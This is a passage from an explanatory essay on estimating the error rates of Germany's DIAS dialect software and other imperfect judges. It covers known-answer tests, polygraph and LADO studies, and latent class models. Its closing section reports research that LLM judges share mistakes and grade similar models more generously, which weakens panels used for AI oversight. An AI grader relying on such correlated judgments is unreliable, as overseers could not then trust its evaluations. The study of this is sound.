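| Heidelberg | 354 | 2 | 0.6% |
| Bonn | 88 | 4 | 4.5% |
| Suhl | 292 | 98 | 33.6% |
| Dresden | 93 | 42 | 45.2% |
| Eisenhüttenstadt | 112 | 61 | 54.5% |

Applicants in Eisenhüttenstadt are unlikely to have lied almost a hundred times as often as those in Heidelberg. The software may have suited the Eisenhüttenstadt applicants less well. Half of the people recorded there said they came from Sudan or Chad, and none of the five Arabic groups is specific to either country. In Heidelberg, only one of 510 people claimed to be Sudanese, and nobody claimed to be from Chad. But Suhl also had only one Sudanese applicant, and a third of its coded reports contradicted applicants' claims. The offices may also have understood the entry differently. A clerk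 in one might have recorded the software's result, while a clerk in another recorded whether any doubt remained after the interview.

For later years the German government published only percentages. Reports did not support the claim in 22% of cases in 2022 and 19% in the first half of 2023. The government withheld the absolute numbers because, it said, staff had entered the data by hand and their reliability was limited. Its answers also differ on the total number of runs in 2022, which was 29,632 in the 2023 answer and 28,595 in the 2026 answer.

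In the first half of 2024, the share of reports contradicting the applicant fell to 9%. Riemer and colleagues misread this as an improvement in accuracy because the other 91% supported the applicant. The 91% includes any reports that wrongly supported an impostor's claim, and software that supported every claim would score 100%. The fall may be due in large part to a change in which offices used the software. Heidelberg, where almost no report had contradicted an applicant in 2018, made 31% of the runs in 2024.

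### From flags back to false claims

How many of the 427 applicants with unfavourable reports were lying? The share of applicants flagged, *f*, is made up of flags on false claims and flags on true ones. With *p* again standing for the share of false claims, *s* for the detection rate and *a* for the false-flag rate:

*f* = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *a*

Multiplying out the last term gives *f* = *a* + *p* × (*s* − *a*). Subtracting *a* from both sides and dividing by *s* − *a* then gives Rogan and Gladen's correction:

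*p* = (*f* − *a*) ÷ (*s* − *a*)

Taken at face value, the 85% recognition rate might mean that the software flags 85% of false claims and 15% of true ones. With *f* at 18.3%, the share of false claims would then be (18.3 − 15) ÷ (85 − 15), or 4.7%, which is about 110 of the 2,333 applicants. The software would have flagged 94 of them along with 333 honest applicants, so 78% of those flagged would have been telling the truth.

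If the false-flag rate is 10% instead, the share of false claims more than doubles to 11%, and 49% of the flagged applicants were honest. The table shows how much these results depend on the two assumed rates.

| Assumed false-flag rate | Assumed detection rate | Share of false claims | Flagged applicants who told the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 21.5% | 0% |
| 5% | 85% | 16.6% | 23% |
| 10% | 85% | 11.1% | 49% |
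| 10% | 50% | 20.8% | 43% |
| 15% | 85% | 4.7% | 78% |
| 18.3% | any higher rate | 0% | 100% |

Every row fits the 427 flags exactly. The later figures also fit more than one explanation. For example, BAMF would have seen the 19% flag rate of early 2023 if nobody had lied and the software had flagged 19% of honest applicants. The small fall from 22% in 2022 is also ambiguous, because BAMF both retrained the models and dropped Pashto in 2023.

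The formula can still rule out some guesses. For the first half of 2024, when *f* was 9%, a false-flag rate of 15% and a detection rate of 85% would imply that −8.6% of claims were false, which is impossible. If the software flags false claims at least as often as true ones, the false-flag rate cannot exceed the overall share flagged, so it was at most 9% among the reports coded in that period and at most 18.3% among those coded in 2018.

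In Heidelberg the ceiling in 2018 was 0.6%, since only two of the 354 coded reports contradicted the applicant. At a false-flag rate of 10%, about 35 would have done so even if every applicant had been honest. Either the software hardly ever contradicted honest applicants there, or staff hardly ever recorded it when it did. If staff left contradictions unrecorded, the ceiling is unreliable, because the rate then depends on what staff recorded as well as on the software.

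### Why the recognition rate cannot fill the gap

The recognition rate is the only tested figure available for the formula, but it applies to applicants only if they are as easy to recognise as the people in the test recordings. Manzotti relies on a similar assumption when she concludes from the official rates that the software gives a wrong result for around 20% of applicants. Applicants may well be harder to recognise, because the mixed and minority speech that misleads human analysts is likely to cause errors in DIAS too, as Verfassungsblog points out. On the other hand, many applicants claim to be Syrian, and Levantine is the group that the software recognises best.

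Even a correct recognition rate for applicants would not be enough, because a flag depends on the claim as well as the dialect. Jordanians and Syrians both speak Levantine Arabic, so the software can identify a Jordanian's dialect correctly and still support his false claim to be Syrian. If 100 people falsely claim to be Syrian, 40 from Jordan or Lebanon and 60 from Egypt or Algeria, software with a recognition rate of 100% would flag the 60 and miss the 40, giving a detection rate of 60%. If 5% of the honest Syrians grew up in the Gulf and speak Gulf Arabic, the software would flag all of them too, giving a false-flag rate of 5%.

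Nobody has published a detection rate for DIAS. To measure one, testers would need recordings of people making false claims, including some who disguise their speech. BAMF keeps details of the software secret so that applicants cannot practise such disguise, but the official descriptions of the test set mention only validated dialect samples.

The recognition test also leaves out the step in which staff turn the software's output into a flag. DIAS reports several probabilities, but staff had to record either that the report supported the claim or that it did not. A result of 55% Iraqi and 45% Levantine for a man who says he is Syrian could reasonably be recorded either way. Two clerks who judge such cases differently would produce different false-flag rates from the same software.

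The interviewer normally has the report beforehand and uses it to prepare questions, so a flagged applicant can expect closer questioning about his home than one whose report raised no doubts. Close questioning turns up gaps and contradictions in honest accounts as well as false ones. If the interviewer then disbelieves the applicant, that conclusion is partly a result of the flag and is not an independent check on it. The Bundesregierung also had no figures on how often an unfavourable report led to a rejection. When asked how many contradictions the interviews had cleared up, it described the procedure but gave no number.

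As of 2026, the government holds that DIAS results can neither confirm nor refute what applicants say about their origin. This fairly describes the evidence, but it makes it hard to justify using the percentages of "supporting" reports to measure how well the software works.

### The planned European tool

Other countries may soon rely on similar software. AlgorithmWatch reported that Austria, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Greece, Switzerland and Lithuania were taking part in a pilot project with BAMF to build DIAS into a common language test. The European Union Agency for Asylum then announced a larger plan in its 2023 digital strategy. Manzotti describes a ten-year project in which the agency would first coordinate the countries involved and develop common standards. Once its legal mandate allowed, it would set up an automatic language detection tool and a pool of human analysts for a second,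 closer look.

The strategy describes the German system as giving a "fast and reliable assessment" of origin. The system is fast, since it uses a two-minute recording, but the public evidence that it is reliable comes mainly from BAMF's own tests of dialect recognition. Those tests provide little information about how often the software wrongly contradicts an honest applicant.

Manzotti expects the European tool to draw heavily on DIAS and thinks officials will probably use it during the screening of new arrivals, which lasts at most seven days at the border. The review by an analyst would probably come only later, during the asylum procedure.

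A flag from a shared tool would also be weaker evidence in countries where fewer applicants lie, even if the tool's detection rate and false-flag rate were the same everywhere.

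## Building a test set whose answers are known

BAMF's dialect tests leave DIAS's detection rate and false-flag rate unknown. Measuring them requires a *known-answer test*, in which the testers know the true labels and hide them from the software or the analyst. Suitable people are hard to find because asylum offices order language analysis for applicants without reliable papers, and people who can easily prove their origin probably differ from those applicants in other ways too.

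### Where known answers come from

Volunteers with documents are the easiest to find. A tester could record a hundred Syrian students in Berlin who have passports and school certificates. If DIAS contradicted twelve of them, its false-flag rate among such students would be about 12%. But these students are more likely to have finished school in a Syrian city than the boy who left a village near Damascus at thirteen. They also have nothing to fear from the recording. Universiteit Leiden's *People can be expelled to countries that they don't come from* (2010), an article about Joachim Detailleur's master's thesis on language analysis, points out that people who feel ill at ease speak differently. Because all the students are telling the truth, the test cannot measure DIAS's detection rate.

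A tester can also plant cases by slipping recordings of known speakers into an analyst's ordinary work. This is useful because human judges may take more care when they know they are being tested. Researchers who study human supervision of AI systems plant cases for the same reason. *LADO as forensic speaker profiling* (Foulkes, French and Wilson, 2019) reports that the Swedish firm Sprakab says it tests its native-speaker analysts blind and "continuously". The IND says that a linguist makes sure its analysts keep meeting its quality standards. Neither statement includes an error rate. The tester also still has to find speakers, who will usually be volunteers again.

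Sometimes the truth about a real case comes out later. Foulkes and colleagues describe a man whom British police arrested in 2005 for using a dead child's name on a passport application. He called himself Lord Buckingham and refused to say who he was. A team of phoneticians found his mixed accent very hard to place but decided he was most likely American. A few days later, a woman in Florida recognised her brother in a photograph, and fingerprints confirmed his identity. This identification provides a good label because it did not depend on the phoneticians' conclusion. But experts choose which of their cases to write about, so a few published successes cannot provide an error rate.

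Finally, an experimenter can tell people to lie. The labels are then certain, and the experimenter can recruit as many liars as the test needs. For example, the experimenter can pay people to pretend they come from a place they know only slightly. The weakness is that these liars are following instructions and lose nothing if caught. Researchers know this problem best from polygraph studies.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

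A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. In a typical laboratory study, researchers tell some subjects to commit a mock crime, such as taking money from a desk, and then deny it. Other subjects deny it truthfully. An examiner reads the charts without knowing which subjects are lying.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed such studies. Across 52 laboratory datasets, the median "accuracy index" was 0.86. The index is the probability that a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person's. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1, so 0.86 is well above chance, but it doesn't mean that 86% of verdicts are right. The few field studies of acceptable quality, which used real suspects, scored about as high.

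The National Research Council nonetheless called the evidence "scanty and scientifically weak" and expected the test to be less accurate in real investigations than in the studies. A student in a mock crime has little to fear, but an innocent employee may be terrified of losing a job, and a real spy may have practised beating the test. Examiners in the studies also asked about a particular event, such as a theft, whereas security agencies wanted to screen thousands of employees for anything they might be hiding.

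To illustrate screening, the National Research Council imagined an agency giving 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. The agency can choose how suspicious a chart must look to count as a failure.

| The agency's aim | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Spare most loyal employees | 2 | 8 | 39 |

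With the first setting, only one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. The same test detects 80% of liars and flags 16% of truthful people, so in a laboratory where half the subjects lie, 83% of those who failed would be liars. A report that gave only the 83% would badly mislead the agency about how likely someone who fails is to be a spy.

### When only confessions count

A field study has to establish who was guilty, usually by relying on confessions. Few people confess to crimes they did not commit, but confessions are a flawed reference standard because the test result affects who gets the chance to confess.

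Suppose 100 guilty people take a test that is no better than a coin toss, and 50 fail. The police question only those who failed, and 15 of them confess. A researcher who accepts only cases confirmed by confession has 15 guilty people, all of whom failed the test. The measured detection rate is 100%, but the real one is 50%, because the 50 guilty people who passed were never questioned and so never confessed. A study ten times as large would have 150 confessions and still measure a detection rate of 100%.

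The study also underestimates the false-flag rate. An innocent person who fails has nothing to confess, so the case stays unsolved and never enters the study. An innocent person who passes enters the study if another suspect in the case fails and confesses. The study therefore includes many innocent people who passed and hardly any who failed, and a test no better than a coin toss can appear to almost never miss a guilty person or flag an innocent one.

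The bias would disappear if the police questioned people who passed the test as hard as people who failed. If 30 of the 100 guilty people then confessed, about 15 of them would have failed and 15 would have passed, which gives the correct rate of 50%. Evidence such as fingerprints also works if investigators look for it as thoroughly when a suspect passes as when one fails.

### Applicants who later gave their real names

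Detailleur quoted two reports that put the share of wrong results in language analysis at 13% and 25%, but Universiteit Leiden does not describe how either figure was obtained. The 13% may come from the 1996 Swedish evaluation, which relied on border officials' decisions.

Better evidence came from an amnesty that the Netherlands granted in 2007 to a group of people whose asylum claims it had rejected. Some of them could then give their real identities without losing their status. Wilson reports that this let the Dutch service check its conclusions in 124 old cases. *The role of linguists and native speakers in language analysis* (Cambier-Langeveld, 2010) looks closely at eight of these cases in which an outside expert had also examined the applicant's speech. Cambier-Langeveld worked for the Dutch service. The service had used its usual pairs of native speaker and linguist, while most of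 the outside experts were linguists who were not native speakers of the language.

| Claimed origin | Established origin | Dutch service | Outside expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | Nigeria | Nigeria | Sudan is plausible |
| Sierra Leone | Ghana | Not Sierra Leone | Not Sierra Leone |
| Azerbaijan | Armenia | Armenia | Cannot tell |
| Azerbaijan | Armenia | Armenia | Cannot tell |
| Sierra Leone | Nigeria | Nigeria | Probably Sierra Leone |
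| Sierra Leone | Nigeria | Possibly Nigeria | Probably Sierra Leone |
| Saudi Arabia | Jordan | Iraq | Saudi Arabia is possible |
| Azerbaijan | Armenia | Armenia | Almost certainly Azerbaijan |

The Dutch service rejected all eight false claims, although it named the wrong country for the Jordanian. The outside experts rejected one, supported five and could not decide on two. The one correct rejection came from the only expert who was both a linguist and a native speaker. Cambier-Langeveld concluded that only testing, and not qualifications, language background or confidence, can show who judges origin reliably.

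Her conclusion is sensible, but the service's perfect score is very weak evidence of its accuracy. All eight claims were false, so an analyst who rejected everybody would have scored just as well. Maaike Verrips of De Taalstudio objected that the eight included only false claimants whom the service had already caught. The amnesty works much like the police questioning in the polygraph example. Impostors who fooled the analysts were more likely to receive asylum, and therefore less likely to be among the rejected applicants who later had a reason to tell the truth. The data would therefore leave out most of the impostors the service failed to catch.

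The outside experts' results are harder to dismiss, because nobody chose the cases based on whether these experts had been right. They missed false claims that someone else had caught. Fraser (2011) replied that these experts did not meet the requirements of the 2004 guidelines, so their failures are weak evidence about properly qualified linguists. One was a professor of Armenian studies. Cambier-Langeveld answered that all of them had training in linguistics and that at least one had played a key role in writing the guidelines. Both could be right about the experts, and eight cases are too few to settle what kind of training matters.

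The Dutch service later gave Wilson 122 recordings for a proper test. They averaged 31 minutes, and each came with both the applicant's claimed origin and their established origin. Wilson invited five organisations to analyse them. All showed interest at first, but one stopped replying and another decided the project did not suit its research interests. Only one agreed to take part as planned, and the test never took place.

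Even if it had, the recordings would have been much better for measuring how often analysts catch false claims than how often they wrongly reject true ones. The claim was false in 113 recordings and true in only nine. An analyst who knew this could score 93% by rejecting everybody, and Cambier-Langeveld's article had already made the imbalance public. Nine honest applicants are also too few to reliably reveal a high rate of wrongful rejection, since an analyst who wrongly rejects a quarter of honest people would still have about one chance in 13 of accepting all nine.

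### Seven voices from West Africa

Wilson ran a smaller test in 2009 with speakers recruited for the purpose. Forty-two people listened online to seven speakers of English, five from Ghana and two from Nigeria, and judged whether each was speaking Ghanaian English. They answered on a five-point scale from "highly probable" to "highly unlikely", with "unsure" in the middle. The listeners were Ghanaians with no training in linguistics, British linguistics students, academic phoneticians, and professional LADO analysts. All except the Ghanaians received three pages on how Ghanaians pronounce English.

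The Ghanaians were right 86% of the time and the LADO professionals 50%. When Wilson left out the "unsure" answers, the professionals rose to 55%, still well below the phoneticians at 81%. The students scored 68%. Five of the seven voices were Ghanaian, so a listener who accepted every voice as Ghanaian would have scored 71%, more than either the students or the professionals.

The professionals' poor score does not measure how well they do their jobs. None of them specialised in these varieties of English. They had only short recordings, and some could not consult a native speaker as they normally would. None of the speakers was trying to pass as Ghanaian. A fairer test would send each agency a full-length recording and let it produce a report in the usual way, which is roughly what Wilson later tried to arrange.

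The results also depended heavily on the choice of voices. One speaker misled 44% of the Ghanaians but only 10% of the academics, while another misled 11% of the Ghanaians and 40% of the academics. With seven different voices, the groups might have ranked differently. Adding listeners would not solve this, because the study would still have only two Nigerian speakers for estimating how often listeners accept an outsider. Every group mistakenly accepted outsiders more often than it rejected real Ghanaians. Listeners' confidence did not correlate significantly with whether they were right.

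Foulkes and colleagues mention one other study that compared native speakers with linguists, by Hedegard in 2015. Native speakers did at least as well as linguists who specialised in the language concerned. The two studies are a reason to include native speakers in the work, but they provide no error rate for asylum cases.

### The same software on new recordings

Dialect software can do well on a test for reasons unrelated to dialect. If all the Moroccan recordings come from one television programme, the software may learn the sound of the studio. A good score on other recordings from that programme would then be weak evidence of how well the software works on telephone calls.

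Results from NADI (Nuanced Arabic Dialect Identification), an annual competition whose organisers hide the labels of the final test recordings, show the size of this effect. The 2025 contest covered eight dialects, including Algerian, Palestinian and Yemeni (*NADI 2025*, 2025). *ELYADATA & LIA at NADI 2025* (Elleuch, Saidi and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry. After training on a large separate collection, the software classified 78% of the contest's practice recordings correctly. After further training on 12,900 labelled recordings from the organisers, it classified 98% of the practice recordings correctly, but 80% of the final test recordings.

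Elleuch and colleagues do not explain the drop. They used the practice recordings to decide when to stop training, which probably contributed, because doing so tends to raise the score on those recordings in particular. The final recordings may also have differed in other ways. Anyone who had seen only the 98% score would have expected one error in 50, but the classifier made one in five on the final recordings.

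The 2026 contest tested systems more directly on new recordings. *NADI 2026* (Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers collected fresh speech from 18 cities in six countries and told the teams only that the countries would be among 20 possible labels. The organisers' own basic system had scored 81% on recordings like those it had learned from, but scored 29% on the new ones. The best team reached 56%. The change in countries may explain some of the drop, since a few dialects are harder than others, and Sullivan and colleagues concede that the task may have been too difficult.

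*Acoustic domain shift in spoken language identification* (Derrida, 2026) found that a system's scores on familiar recordings do not reliably predict how well it performs in new acoustic conditions, so a developer cannot avoid the problem by picking the system with the best scores. Training methods meant to make systems more robust did no better than ordinary training.

DIAS has an easier task than the contest entries because it analyses at least two minutes of speech, while the 2025 recordings averaged about four seconds, according to Biswas, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *MarsadLab at NADI Shared Task*. Their software, which came third with 62%, often confused Moroccan with Algerian, and DIAS puts both in its Maghrebi group. DIAS could therefore be much more accurate than 56% on unfamiliar recordings, but the drop in accuracy should still worry BAMF. BAMF did not use its test recordings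 to build the language models, which is necessary but not sufficient. If those recordings came from the same purchased collections as the ones used to build the models, the published 87% measures accuracy on familiar material, whereas applicants speaking on a BAMF telephone are a new source.

### Estimating age from a face

Britain is considering a similar tool for checking age, another fact that identity documents would normally establish. Some asylum seekers say they are under 18, which would entitle them to be treated as children, and officials do not always believe them. In July 2025 Angela Eagle, then the minister for border security and asylum, told Parliament that the Home Office would test software that estimates age from a photograph. If the tests went well, the department hoped to start using it in age assessments during 2026. Eagle said the software had been trained on millions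 of pictures of people whose ages could be verified, and that its estimates had a known degree of accuracy.

Known answers are plentiful for estimating age from photographs, because millions of people have both a photograph and a birth certificate. But testing on these photographs measures accuracy only for people like those in them. A teenager who has spent a year travelling, sleeping badly and working outdoors may look older than a British pupil of the same age, and close to the age limit even a small difference in apparent age can change the classification.

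Suppose the software's estimates are right on average and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. It would classify 37% of people who have just turned 17 as 18 or older. If hardship makes applicants look one year older, the figure rises to 50%. The office could treat people as adults only when the estimate is 21 or higher, which would reduce the two figures to 9% and 16%. But it would then treat most 20-year-olds as children, and might house some of them with younger teenagers.

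To find out whether such a shift exists, testers would need photographs of asylum seekers who can prove their ages. Some applicants obtain a birth certificate after they arrive, and their first photographs would make a useful test set. The selection problem returns if applicants look for papers mainly because an official has called them adults. Social workers who had not seen the software's estimates could provide more labels, but they can misjudge an age too.

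### A checklist for comparing test cases with real ones

Before applying an error rate from a test to real applicants, a tester should check how the two groups differ in at least these respects:

- Stakes: a volunteer can go home after a bad result, while an applicant may be deported. High stakes can make honest people guarded and liars better prepared, so a test without them may misstate both error rates.
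- Stress: fear, exhaustion and illness affect how people speak, and perhaps how old they look. Recording volunteers in a real interview room, with an official asking the questions, would reproduce only a little of this.
- Recording channel: this is the cheapest difference to remove. Volunteers can describe the same picture, over the same telephone line, for the same length of time as applicants.
- Mix of cases: suppose the false-flag rate is 4% for people who left home as adults and 20% for those who left as children. A test in which a tenth of the speakers left as children gives an overall rate of 5.6%, but if half of the real applicants did, their rate is 12%. Testers should publish a rate for each group, so that an office can work out the average for its own applicants.
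- Motive to deceive: an experimenter assigns a false origin to a subject who may have an hour to prepare. A real impostor can choose a country whose dialect is close to his own and practise for months, so the detection rate measured in the experiment is probably too high.

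## Estimating accuracy from agreement between imperfect judges

A known-answer test needs people of verified origin, who may differ from real applicants. Statisticians can instead have several judges assess the same real applicants, then estimate each judge's accuracy from how often the judges agree. A judge can be anything that classifies cases, including a linguist, a blood test or a piece of software.

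Suppose three friends take a quiz and lose the answer key. Ann and Ben gave the same answer to nearly every question, while Carl often differed from both. Each question had many possible answers, so Ann and Ben would rarely have picked the same wrong one by chance. They are probably both good at quizzes, and Carl is probably worse. But if Ben copied from Ann, their agreement isn't evidence that either was right.

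### Counting unknowns

One judge's flags give an office one number for three unknowns: the share of false claims, the detection rate and the false-flag rate. A second judge adds another detection rate and false-flag rate, making five unknowns. The office can now observe the shares of applicants flagged by both judges, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. These four shares add up to 100%, so they give the office only three separate numbers for the five unknowns.

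With *R* judges, there are 2*R* + 1 unknowns and 2ᴿ − 1 observed numbers. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) gives this count for medical tests.

| Judges | Groups of cases | Numbers observed | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 |

The count relies on *conditional independence*, the assumption that among cases with the same true label, one judge's errors don't help predict another's. For example, if DIAS flags 80% of false claims and a linguist flags 70%, then 56% of false claims should be flagged by both. Without the assumption, the share flagged by both would be another unknown.

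### Two tests in two populations

Two judges are enough to estimate error rates if they assess two groups with different shares of false claims. The method, from Hui and Walter's *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980), assumes that each judge has the same error rates in both groups. The second group then adds three observed numbers but only one unknown, its share of false claims, so there are six observed numbers and six unknowns in total.

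"Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests" (Hui and Walter, 1980) estimates the accuracy of two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, without knowing who had the disease. The data came from 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people in a study at a sanatorium in Missouri. The paper estimates that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had tuberculosis, and that Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and Tine 3.1%.

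The sanatorium study also included 362 patients in whom doctors had confirmed tuberculosis by growing the bacteria. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of them and the Tine test 3.3%, so the estimated miss rates were good. Hui and Walter had no such check on the estimated false positive rates. They thought it reasonable to assume independence for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but the assumption is much less obviously reasonable for two skin tests.

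An asylum office could try the same calculation with DIAS and a human analyst, using applicants from two cities with very different results, such as Heidelberg, where 0.6% of coded reports contradicted the applicant, and Eisenhüttenstadt, where 54.5% did. But the calculation assumes that each judge has the same error rates in both cities. That assumption is false if the judges wrongly flag a larger share of honest applicants in Eisenhüttenstadt, where many applicants came from Sudan or Chad. The estimated difference in honesty between the cities could then be due to dialect.

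Researchers have also used the method on criminal verdicts. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, describes a study by Gastwirth and Sinclair of 411 American trials from the 1950s, for which both the judge and the jury gave a verdict. Their two groups were burglary and car theft cases. They estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants and judges only 1%. They also estimated that judges convicted 0% of innocent defendants, but the standard error was 40 percentage points, so that estimate is almost uninformative. Because judge and jury heard the same witnesses, a convincing liar could have misled both, and the method would tend to treat their agreement as a sign that they were right.

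### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

With three or more judges, one group of cases is enough. The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who wanted to estimate errors in patients' records when nobody knew the correct entry. It is a *latent class model*, meaning that it treats the true label as a hidden category that influences every judge's verdict. The algorithm works as follows:

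1. Guess the label of each case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate the share of positive cases and each judge's error rates.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each case is positive, given the verdicts on it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, until the figures stop changing.

In step 2, a case with a 70% probability of being positive counts as 0.7 of a positive case and 0.3 of a negative one. The procedure, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", searches for the error rates that would make the observed verdicts most likely.

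Walter and Irwig fitted the same model to the verdicts of three radiologists who had examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lung lining. At least two radiologists saw thickening in 76 men. If the majority was always right, the first radiologist missed 11 of the 76, or 14.5%.

The first radiologist was also alone in seeing thickening in 23 men, whom the majority vote counts as healthy. Step 3 is less certain about them. At the starting error rates, 3.4% of affected men would get this combination of verdicts, compared with 1.35% of healthy men. Since only 4.5% of the men start out as affected, the probability that one of the 23 is affected is:

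(4.5% × 3.4%) ÷ (4.5% × 3.4% + 95.5% × 1.35%) = 10.5%

Applying the same update to every man raises the first radiologist's estimated miss rate from 14.5% to about 17%. The final estimates are 23.5% for the first radiologist and 35.6% and 25.1% for the other two. All three miss rates had looked lower under the majority vote because it counted a man as healthy whenever two radiologists missed the thickening. The final estimates are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 90 of the men were affected.

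More categories make the estimates less stable because there are more error rates to estimate. In Dawid and Skene's example, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, which requires 60 error rates. Programmers also use their algorithm to merge cheap labels into training data. Some payment schemes for judges reward informative patterns of agreement.

### Three judges, worked by hand

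Suppose three judges classify 90%, 80% and 70% of applicants correctly. Half of all claims are false, and each judge is equally accurate on true and false ones. The office doesn't know these accuracies and sees only how often each pair of judges agrees. Judges 1 and 2 agree when both are right (90% × 80% = 72%) or both are wrong (10% × 20% = 2%), so they agree 74% of the time. Judges 1 and 3 agree 66% of the time, and judges 2 and 3 agree 62% of the time.

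Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so it helps to rescale agreement to make chance equal to 0 and perfect agreement equal to 1:

*e* = 2 × agreement − 1

The three pairs have *e*₁₂ = 0.48, *e*₁₃ = 0.32 and *e*₂₃ = 0.24. Rescaling accuracy in the same way gives each judge a value *v*, which is 0.8 for judge 1, 0.6 for judge 2 and 0.4 for judge 3. If the judges' errors are independent, the *e* of any pair is the product of their two values. For judges 1 and 2, that is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The office can therefore find judge 1's value by multiplying the two agreements that involve judge 1 and dividing by the one that does not:

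*v*₁ = √(*e*₁₂ × *e*₁₃ ÷ *e*₂₃) = √(0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24) = 0.8

A value of 0.8 means an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3, so the office has recovered all three accuracies without knowing any applicant's true label.

But 0.64 has two square roots, 0.8 and −0.8. Judges who were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree as often as these three. Any solution of a two-label model has a counterpart in which every true label is swapped and the accurate judges are inaccurate. To choose between them, the office has to assume that most of its judges beat chance. Hui and Walter suggest requiring this of the established test. The assumption is usually safe, but it could fail if impostors rehearse textbook Damascus Arabic while honest applicants speak the mixed Arabic of people who have lived in several countries. Judges might then flag honest people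 more often than liars.

Weak judges also make the result sensitive to chance. With 100 applicants, the observed agreement between judges 2 and 3 could easily be 57% or 67% instead of 62%. Judge 1's estimated accuracy would then be 102% or 84%, even if the other two agreements were exactly right.

### When judges share mistakes

Now suppose that judges 1 and 2 both know the speech of Aleppo city but not of the surrounding villages. They are still right 90% and 80% of the time, but they are both wrong about 5% of applicants instead of 2%. Their agreement rises from 74% to 80%, so *e*₁₂ becomes 0.60, and the formula gives:

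| Judge | Real accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | 80% | 84% |
| 3 | 70% | 68% |

The two judges who share mistakes look more accurate than they are, while judge 3, whose mistakes are independent, looks less accurate. The office might therefore dismiss judge 3. Walter and Irwig saw the same possibility in the X-ray study. The second radiologist appeared to be the least accurate, but the verdicts were also consistent with shared errors by the other two.

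The office could not detect these shared errors from the three agreement rates. The formula gives an impossible accuracy, above 100%, only when judges 1 and 2 are both wrong about more than 8.75% of applicants, and they could both be wrong about at most 10%. With three judges, fitting the model uses all the observed numbers and leaves none to test its assumptions. A fourth judge leaves six numbers for a test, but Walter and Irwig warn that the test may miss shared errors and that a poor fit can have other causes.

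If all the judges make the same mistake, the model can count their shared answer as correct. DIAS, a linguist and a native speaker would all classify the speech of the man who grew up in Kuwait as Gulf Arabic. All three may flag his claim to be Syrian, and they may agree just as well about everyone else. Their agreement could show that they recognise dialects accurately, but not how often dialect and nationality differ.

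Spencer makes the same distinction between the hidden category that a model finds and the true label. Uebersax showed that, under common conditions, this hidden category is in effect the one that minimizes the judges' error rates. Spencer collected two studies in which researchers could check the estimates. One compared the results of three hearing tests on 666 people against a gold standard. In the other, 954 University of Maryland graduates answered three questions about bad grades, and researchers compared their answers with the university's records.

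| Test or question | Miss rate estimated from agreement | Miss rate against the gold standard or records |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing test 1 | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Hearing test 2 | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| Hearing test 3 | 10.2% | 24.9% |
| "Did you ever receive a D or F?" | 2.1% | 26.2% |
| "Did you ever receive an unsatisfactory or failing grade?" | 45.1% | 59.0% |
| "What was your worst grade?" | 1.2% | 25.0% |

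The survey is closer to an asylum interview, because the graduates had a reason to misrepresent themselves. About a quarter of those with a D or an F did not admit it when asked directly. Many of them must have given the same false answer to both the first and the third question, whether from embarrassment or poor memory. The model treated these consistent answers as honest, so it estimated that the two questions missed almost nobody. The same error would occur if an impostor told three interviewers the same story.

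Uebersax's result justifies treating such estimates as minimum error rates only if the verdicts depend on the truth entirely through the hidden category. The example above fails this condition, and the method puts judge 3's error rate at 32%, above the true rate of 30%.

### AI models that judge other AI models

Developers often use one large language model to grade another's answers. Panels of models are meant to cancel out individual mistakes, but they work less well the more mistakes the models share. Researchers can measure this overlap on questions with known answers.

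*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On HELM, a set of benchmark results from Stanford, each question had three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. The 71 models agreed 60% of the time on average. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, since two models that both give the correct answer are counted as making the same mistake if the key is wrong.

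Models from the same company or with the same design shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models in general. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer almost every time both were wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. They also showed how shared mistakes distort grading. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% right against 41%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

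Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what such similarity does to a panel. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

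effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

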